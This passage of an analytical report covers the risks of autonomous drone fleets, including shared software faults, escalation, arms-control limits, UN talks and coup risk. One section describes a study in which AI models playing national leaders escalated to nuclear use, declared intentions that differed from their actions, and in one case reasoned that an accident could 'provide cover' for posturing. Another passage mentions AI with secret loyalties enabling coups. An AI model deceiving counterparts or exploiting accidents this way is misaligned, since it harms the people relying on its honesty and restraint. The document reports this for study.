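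Drones that run the same software share its errors, so their risks of failure are not independent. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones on patrol, and each has a 1 per cent chance per day of mistaking a fishing boat for a warship and attacking it. The table compares separate faults, such as damaged cameras, with a single software error that affects every drone under the same conditions.

| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
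| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of mistaken attacks per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a day with none | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 30 in a day | Less than one in a million | 1% |
| Largest number likely in a day | About 20 | 1,000 |

Separate faults and a shared fault can cause the same average number of mistaken attacks, but the shared fault is much more likely to start a war. A rival might accept that ten scattered attacks were accidents, whereas 1,000 at once would look like the start of a war. The shared fault is also harder to find. The army would notice separate faults on the first day, but if a shared fault had a 1 per cent chance of appearing each day, a 30-day trial would have a 74 per cent chance (0.99³⁰) of missing it, however many drones took part.

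Using several kinds of software would limit the damage from each failure but make failures more frequent. If ten groups of 100 drones each ran a different program with the same 1 per cent daily risk, some group would go wrong on about 10 per cent of days, but usually only 100 drones would be involved.

An intruder could have the same effect as a software error. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that a state or a rogue AI could exploit a vulnerability shared by many robots to launch a widespread attack. The paper covers hijacked civilian robots and excludes military robots that a state builds and uses itself. But a military fleet with shared software would have the same weakness, and a third party might exploit it to start a war between two states.

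A shared weakness could also let an intruder disable the whole force, even if its drones were spread over 750 sites to protect them from bombs. If a rival thought it could do this, the surviving share of the force in the first-strike rule would fall towards zero, and so would the threshold.

A rival could not count on such an attack working, because it could not fully test the attack without revealing it, and a software update might remove the flaw the day before. Ukraine's drones come from about 1,300 companies, which makes one fault less likely to affect them all. But many different airframes can carry the same guidance chip, so the number of manufacturers may overstate the variety of software. Updates every two weeks also create frequent opportunities for errors and intrusions.

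### A lower price for going to war

A leader who can attack without risking soldiers' lives may attack more readily. Altmann and Sauer think this applies especially to democracies, where military deaths are politically damaging. They quote Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, who said that drones make it easier for states to use deadly force on other states' territory. They think the incentive to attack becomes strong when an attack risks few casualties, costs little and uses swarms that are hard to stop. They acknowledge that countries do not necessarily use a weapon more just because it is cheap.

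The absence of a crew can also make a crisis easier to contain, because governments feel less pressure to avenge a machine. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

Drone fleets could therefore lead to more small attacks without more large wars. The danger is that a government will go to war expecting few casualties and suffer many. Russia and Ukraine use drones by the million, yet Russia alone has suffered about 1.4 million dead and wounded.

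### Signals that are hard to read

Governments in a crisis try to show resolve without starting a war, or restraint without appearing weak. Autonomous weapons could misread both kinds of signal. The RAND commentary warns that if one side slows its attacks to make room for talks, the other side's weapons might attack harder because they are programmed to exploit every opportunity. They might also mistake a show of force for preparations to attack.

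An army could program its drones to hold fire during a lull, and machines might be better at this than people. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine has no fear or instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait until the enemy has fired. But programming drones this way gives the enemy the first shot, which an army may not want to do if the first salvo could decide the battle.

People can also misread what machines are doing. The commentary describes a hypothetical war in the Baltics around 2030 in which NATO uses swarms to suppress Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO sees this as part of expelling an invasion force. Russia, which relies on some of the same networks for its nuclear forces, could conclude that NATO is trying to disarm it. Russia might then use nuclear weapons while it still can. Precision-guided bombs and missiles have threatened such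 targets since the 1990s, but swarms would increase the danger if they could reach more targets at once.

A government might try to show resolve by giving its weapons more freedom to act. According to Payne, a 2025 study by Schwartz and Horowitz suggests that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because leaders then have less control over whether to carry them out. That loss of control would also make an accident harder to stop. An enemy may also be unable to tell that the weapons have been given more freedom. Altmann and Sauer note that an autonomous weapon can look identical to a remotely controlled one, and that the difference may be a single checkbox in the software.

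### Preventive war

A country may start a war even if it expects no attack soon, because it thinks a rival will later become too powerful to resist. The first-strike rule therefore has to include the harm from waiting when no attack comes, which it has so far left out. If waiting lets a rival gain a lead, and the country expects to lose more from that lead than from fighting now, war looks better even when p is zero.

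*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to powerful AI. Other countries might attack the United States if they thought its AI was about to give it a decisive advantage that threatened their survival, even if they were mistaken. According to the paper, researchers disagree greatly about how likely such an attack is, with Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end.

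An American promise of restraint would be hard to believe, because the gains from breaking it could exceed any penalty the United States faces today, and a later president might have different aims. But other countries may not need complete reassurance, because they would be uncertain about the threat. To feel threatened, they would have to believe that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to gain that advantage, and that it would use it against them.

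Suppose a country expects to lose 100 units if all three steps happen and 60 in a preventive war. If it considers each step 50 per cent likely, given the ones before, its expected loss from waiting is 12.5, so waiting is better than war. If it considers each 90 per cent likely, the expected loss is about 73, and war looks better. Modest doubts about each step can therefore stop a country from starting a war that it would start if it were certain.

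A growing drone fleet is a weaker reason for preventive war than a lead in AI. Rivals can often see factories expanding, they have years to build or copy drones of their own, and an attacker would have to destroy hundreds of workshops to stop production. A lead in AI might grow faster and depend on fewer sites, such as data centres. The early Cold War offers some reassurance, since neither the Soviet Union nor the United States attacked the other to end or preserve the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49.

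### RAND's 2020 wargame

In a wargame that RAND reported in 2020, players fought over East Asia with large numbers of autonomous systems. In an account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, Fukuda describes how China's standoff with the United States and Japan in the game became a battle.

| Move | Result |
| --- | --- |
| China declares that it will impose its will on the region; the United States uses a cyberattack to cut a Chinese carrier off from its AI decision system | Little effect, because the carrier is not very modern |
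| The United States and Japan hold exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous | China only watches |
| China's AI sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The Americans see no point in the move, and the blockade fails |
| China begins unrestricted submarine operations | An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks |
| The United States and Japan send anti-submarine forces | China shoots down uncrewed aircraft |
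| The United States and Japan sink a crewed Chinese submarine | First deaths |
| China fires missiles at the American and Japanese fleets | Damage and casualties; the fleets withdraw and China declares victory |

The American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In Fukuda's account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. The Americans could not interpret a blockade that an AI had designed, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk because nobody would die. But the United States and Japan responded to those losses by sinking a crewed submarine. This weakens the hope that destroying machines will keep a conflict small.

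According to Fukuda, RAND expects escalation to be least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as was mainly the case for the American and Japanese forces. It is most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, as with the Chinese forces. The drawback of the more cautious arrangement was that it left China to choose when to escalate. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that players used the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve.

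The game shows how such a crisis could go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because other players might have made different choices. The players also had to guess what weapons would be able to do years later.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, has many more runs, but it tested AI models as national leaders, not fleets of weapons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

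On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. They moved at the same time, and their actions did not have to match their announcements. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model it was an accident.

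In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated 25 per cent of the time.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. The main text attributes the GPT-5.2 cases to accidents that made its choices more extreme, but some footnotes describe them as deliberate decisions.

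Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. This only moderately supports the worry about time pressure, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. Payne acknowledges that the study cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

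The study also challenges the idea that credible threats keep the peace. When Claude played itself, each side was credible to the other, yet both reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. GPT-5.2 was just as credible when it played itself, but that game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. One game per model is too little evidence to show that credibility causes escalation. Each side's beliefs about what the other was willing to do may have mattered more.

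These percentages are not estimates of the risk of a real nuclear war. The models did not face death, voters or advisers, and some of their instructions encouraged them to act, for example by warning that an opportunity might not come again. The study had no human players for comparison, although Payne cites earlier research in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The companies have since released newer models. The results matter most for governments that might let such models advise commanders in a crisis.

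The accidents are more relevant to autonomous fleets. They occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the opponent saw the attack but not the error that caused it. Claude at one point reasoned that its own accident could "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing. A government whose drones attacked by mistake would have to convince its enemy that it had not ordered the attack, and the enemy would have good reason to suspect a lie.

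## Proposed limits on numbers, autonomy and command

Governments, campaigners and researchers have proposed limits on how many autonomous systems a country may own, what their software may do without a person, and who may order them to attack. Diplomats have spent most of their time on autonomy, although a rival would find it much easier to count large ships and aircraft than to check what software does.

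| Limit on | What it would restrict | How others could check | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | Machines in stock | Satellite images, inspections, factory records | Small drones are easy to hide and quick to replace |
| Autonomy | What software may do without a person | Strike records, captured machines | Software can change overnight and is invisible from outside |
| Command | Who can order a fleet to attack | Courts and legislatures at home; rivals mostly cannot | The leader may control the people and software that enforce the limit |

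### Ceilings on small drones

Limits on numbers have worked for weapons that are large, few and slow to build. A 1990 treaty limited NATO and the Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks each in Europe. New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to a combined 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers each. Satellites could photograph silos and tank depots, each side declared where its weapons were, and inspectors could count them on site. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

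Small drones are much harder to count. A 40-foot shipping container holds about 2,000 boxed quadcopters, so a million would fit in 500 containers. If a country spread these over 50 of its 10,000 warehouses, inspectors visiting 18 warehouses at random would have about a 9 per cent chance of finding any drones. They would need about 450 visits to raise that to 90 per cent. Intelligence about where to look would improve the odds, but inspectors would also have to tell military drones from civilian ones, which may come from the same factories.

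A ceiling on drone numbers would give little protection even if every country respected it until a crisis. Ukraine claims to make 10 million drones a year, and at that rate its factories could double a permitted stock of 500,000 in 18 days. A treaty could limit factory capacity instead, but for China that would mean limiting part of its consumer electronics industry. A ceiling would also make good software more valuable, because a country could no longer make up for poor coordination by building more drones.

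### Counting ships, launchers or explosives instead

Large platforms are the best candidates for a numerical limit. Satellites can see uncrewed surface ships in port and big reusable aircraft on runways, and navies plan to own only dozens of such ships. But a limit on large platforms would leave out nearly all the drones now used in Ukraine. Countries would also build up to whatever weight the treaty allowed. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted warships above 10,000 tons, navies built many cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons.

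Cold War treaties counted launchers partly because a missile is easier to hide than a silo or a submarine. Counting launchers might work to some extent for long-range drones like the Shahed, which need a rail or a similar device to take off. But a workshop can make a rail and fit it to an ordinary truck, and a quadcopter doesn't need one. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine launched its drones from wooden cabins on the backs of trucks.

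Limiting explosives seems more promising, since a civilian drone cannot do much damage without them, but a treaty would have to limit artillery too, and few armies would accept that. A million quadcopters carrying half a kilogram each would need 500 tonnes of explosives, which is only enough to fill about 70,000 older American 155-millimetre artillery shells at about 7 kilograms each. A country that makes two million shells a year could hide that amount in an accounting error of less than 4 per cent.

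### Limits on autonomy

A limit on autonomy would restrict what drones may do without a person, but not how many a country may own. Most proposals have two tiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), for example, wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). These rules would probably still allow a ship's automatic missile defence, but would ban a drone that searches a village for people to attack.

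Inspectors could examine 1,000 drones and find that every one waits for an operator's approval, but the owner could remove that requirement the next day with a software update. Limits on hardware would not help much, because a drone can use the same camera and chip to follow a target that a pilot has marked or to search for a new one.

Captured machines provide some evidence. Inspectors could check them for parts that let an operator control the machine, which Russia's V2U apparently lacks. But a manufacturer could pass this test by adding a cheap radio that nobody uses.

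In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking records of strikes rather than the weapons themselves. For each attack, the control station would save what the operator saw, the order and the time. A computer would turn this record into a short code, called a hash, that would change if anyone altered the record. The state would keep the record secret and publish only the hash. If another country later claimed that a machine had chosen the target, inspectors could ask for the record, compute its hash again and compare it with the published one.

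This would make it very hard to rewrite a record after the event, but it would not prove that a person had made a real decision. The software could generate approvals by itself, or an operator could approve a strike every second without looking at the screen. A country at war might also refuse to hand over its records.

Supporters of a ban reply that a rule can work without good verification. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned blinding laser weapons, and no army is known to have used them widely since. But armies had little need for such lasers, whereas autonomy lets drones keep attacking when jamming cuts their radio link. The landmine treaty is a less encouraging precedent, because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it out of fear of a Russian attack.

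States can also interpret a definition to suit themselves. Lundgren and Wood think the definition that the CCW's expert group agreed in September 2026 is far too broad. It covers systems "capable of" attacks that cause deaths. That could include a weapon made only to destroy equipment, because debris might fall on a town. A government that wants to keep such a weapon therefore has a reason to argue for a narrower reading.

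### The UN talks

The UN General Assembly has voted on non-binding resolutions about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on them before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
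| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | Unknown | Unknown |

The vote with 156 in favour took place on 6 November 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) says that the resolution asked the CCW's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation". The campaign was disappointed that the resolution did not start negotiations. The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). More states voted this time, so the higher total does not necessarily mean that any government changed its mind.

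The United States and Russia were among the opponents in November 2025. The United States had not voted against the 2024 resolution, which only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed, according to the UN.

The CCW's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations beforehand, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and gives the agreed word as "develop", probably a different translation of the same term.

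Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes further than the old one, under which the experts worked only on elements of a possible instrument. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can still block the final text in 2028.

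The treaty's supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and would probably get a stronger text. However, the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties and would probably stay out of this one too.

### Where the main states stand

According to Stop Killer Robots, 42 of the states that want a treaty said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. None of the seven states that proposed negotiations in 2026 is among the largest known drone producers, so they would give up less under a treaty than the countries they need to persuade.

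The United States opposes a binding treaty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Its votes on a separate resolution about military AI were consistent with this. Roll calls in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) show that it was the only country to vote against the first operative paragraph, which affirms that international law, including human rights law, applies to military AI. Russia abstained.

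American policy does not require a person to approve every strike. Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For a weapon that chooses its own targets, that judgement may mean deciding where, when and against what kind of target to launch it. Senior officials normally have to review such a weapon before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without congressional approval.

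Russia denies that autonomous weapons need new rules. Its delegate said it was "unacceptable to exaggerate the risks" of military AI, which he said could reduce errors, according to an unofficial transcript of the UN's *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). He also objected to "responsible use" as a Western concept with no basis in the laws of war. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) says the resolution had an "unacceptable goal". Russia wants any talks to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto.

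China is more favourable to new rules, but it would ban very little. It voted for the military AI resolution as a whole and for every paragraph put to a separate vote. In 2022 it proposed banning autonomous weapons that are lethal, need no human at any point in their task, cannot be stopped after launch, kill indiscriminately and learn by themselves in ways people do not expect. A ban that required all five features would not cover a weapon that its owner could recall. Few armies would want a weapon with all five, so China could support such a ban while giving up almost nothing of military value.

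### One leader and ten million drones

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not stop leaders from using drones against people in their own country. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers wars, including civil wars, but not riots and other internal disturbances. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, lists the misuse of AI to seize power among his five main worries, and has warned that one leader could direct 10 million drones without soldiers who could refuse orders.

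Refusals to follow orders have mattered in the past, but they are an unreliable safeguard. In August 1991 a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders went ahead without him.

The number of people who can refuse an order depends on how many drones each pilot controls. Flying 10 million drones at once takes 10 million pilots at one drone each, 50,000 pilots at 200 drones each, and only one person if the whole fleet can follow a single order. People still have to charge, arm and launch the drones. If one technician can prepare 20 a day, launching all 10 million in a day would take 500,000 technicians. They could also refuse, although they might not know what the targets were.

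A leader would probably need far fewer than 10 million drones to seize power. At the same rate, 500 loyal technicians could launch 10,000 drones in a day, which might be enough to frighten a capital city into submission. The danger could therefore arise long before any country has the fleet Amodei describes, although nearly every drone still needs a pilot.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems to which a developer has given a secret loyalty, and a small group with sole access to the most capable AI. Such AI could do the work of officials, analysts and hackers as well as soldiers, so a seizure of power might not depend on drones.

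The argument assumes AI much more capable than today's. A new ruler would also need taxpayers, engineers and neighbouring states to cooperate after the coup, and some military units might fight back with their own drones. But for the argument to hold, AI only has to replace enough people that a leader can manage with a loyal few.

### Sharing command

One remedy is to require several people to authorise an attack. A fleet's software could reject any attack order not digitally signed by at least three of five officials, such as a minister, a general, a judge and two legislators. If each had a 20 per cent chance of joining a plot, independently of the others, the chance that at least three would join would be about 6 per cent. If war made each official unreachable 20 per cent of the time, at least three would still be reachable 94 per cent of the time. If all five signatures were required,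 the officials could authorise an attack only 33 per cent of the time.

The calculation is too optimistic if the leader appoints all five officials, because their loyalties would be linked. Another objection is that nobody can collect three signatures while a missile is seconds away. The officials could approve a whole mission in advance, with limits on its area, duration and targets, but a vague mission would return most of the power to the leader.

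American nuclear launch procedures show that several people can take part in an attack without having a say in whether it happens. Two officers have to act together to launch a missile, so neither can start a war alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

Independent oversight could catch abuses that the signatories miss. Amodei has suggested involving branches of government other than the executive. Judges or legislators could examine the orders and records of strikes, but they might be too slow to stop a two-day coup. A leader may also be able to remove the overseers. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

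A government could also build legal limits into the machines, for example by blocking attacks inside its own borders. Ukraine could not accept that rule, because it is fighting an invasion on its own territory. Software would also have difficulty telling an unlawful order from a lawful one. Amodei describes AI systems as unpredictable and hard to control, so a drone army that can reject illegal orders might reject legal ones too. Whoever controls the updates could remove the limits, so updates should need the same signatures as attacks.

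Dividing a fleet between several commanders, with software from different companies, would make it harder for one person to use the whole fleet and reduce the risk from a single software fault. But the fleet would also be harder to coordinate in war, so the armed forces would probably resist. The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command may instead put more of the American fleet under one officer.

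Rivals would have almost no way to check such arrangements. Governments also dislike outside demands about command, even when they accept the principle behind them. In 2022 the American, British and French governments promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But in December 2025 all three, along with Russia, voted against a General Assembly resolution that called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN.

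### Hotlines, notice of exercises and rules for encounters

Countries that reject limits on their fleets can still try to prevent accidents. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

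If a software fault made hundreds of drones attack by mistake, a government could use such a channel to explain within minutes. This would work only if the other government answered and believed the explanation. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Strike records with a published hash could make an explanation more credible, since the government could not have invented them after the attack.

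Advance notice of exercises could stop a rival from mistaking a large drone launch for an attack. Under the Vienna Document, which covers Europe and Central Asia, states should give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. An exercise with 10,000 drones and 500 soldiers would fall below both thresholds. States could add a threshold for drones, which would be easier to check than a ceiling on stocks because thousands of drones in the air are hard to hide. But a state can falsely describe preparations for an attack as exercises, as Russia did before it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

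Rules for encounters already exist for crewed ships and aircraft. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would keep their distance, signal their manoeuvres and not simulate attacks on each other. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in a 2021 CNAS paper. Such an agreement could include a common signal that a vehicle has no crew, a shared rule about which way to turn, and areas that autonomous weapons may not enter.

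Uncrewed systems have already been involved in incidents between rival militaries. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea and returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the Reaper's operators had to bring it down in the water. Neither incident led to fighting, but people controlled the response each time.

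Minimum-distance rules would be easier to check than any limit on software, because each side could see whether the other kept its distance. The distance would have to be large enough to give people time to react. Two groups of quadcopters flying towards each other would cover 5 kilometres in about two minutes, but 500 metres in only about 12 seconds. A rival could exploit a fixed distance by flying at the other side's drones to push them out of an area, so the rules would have to specify which side gives way.
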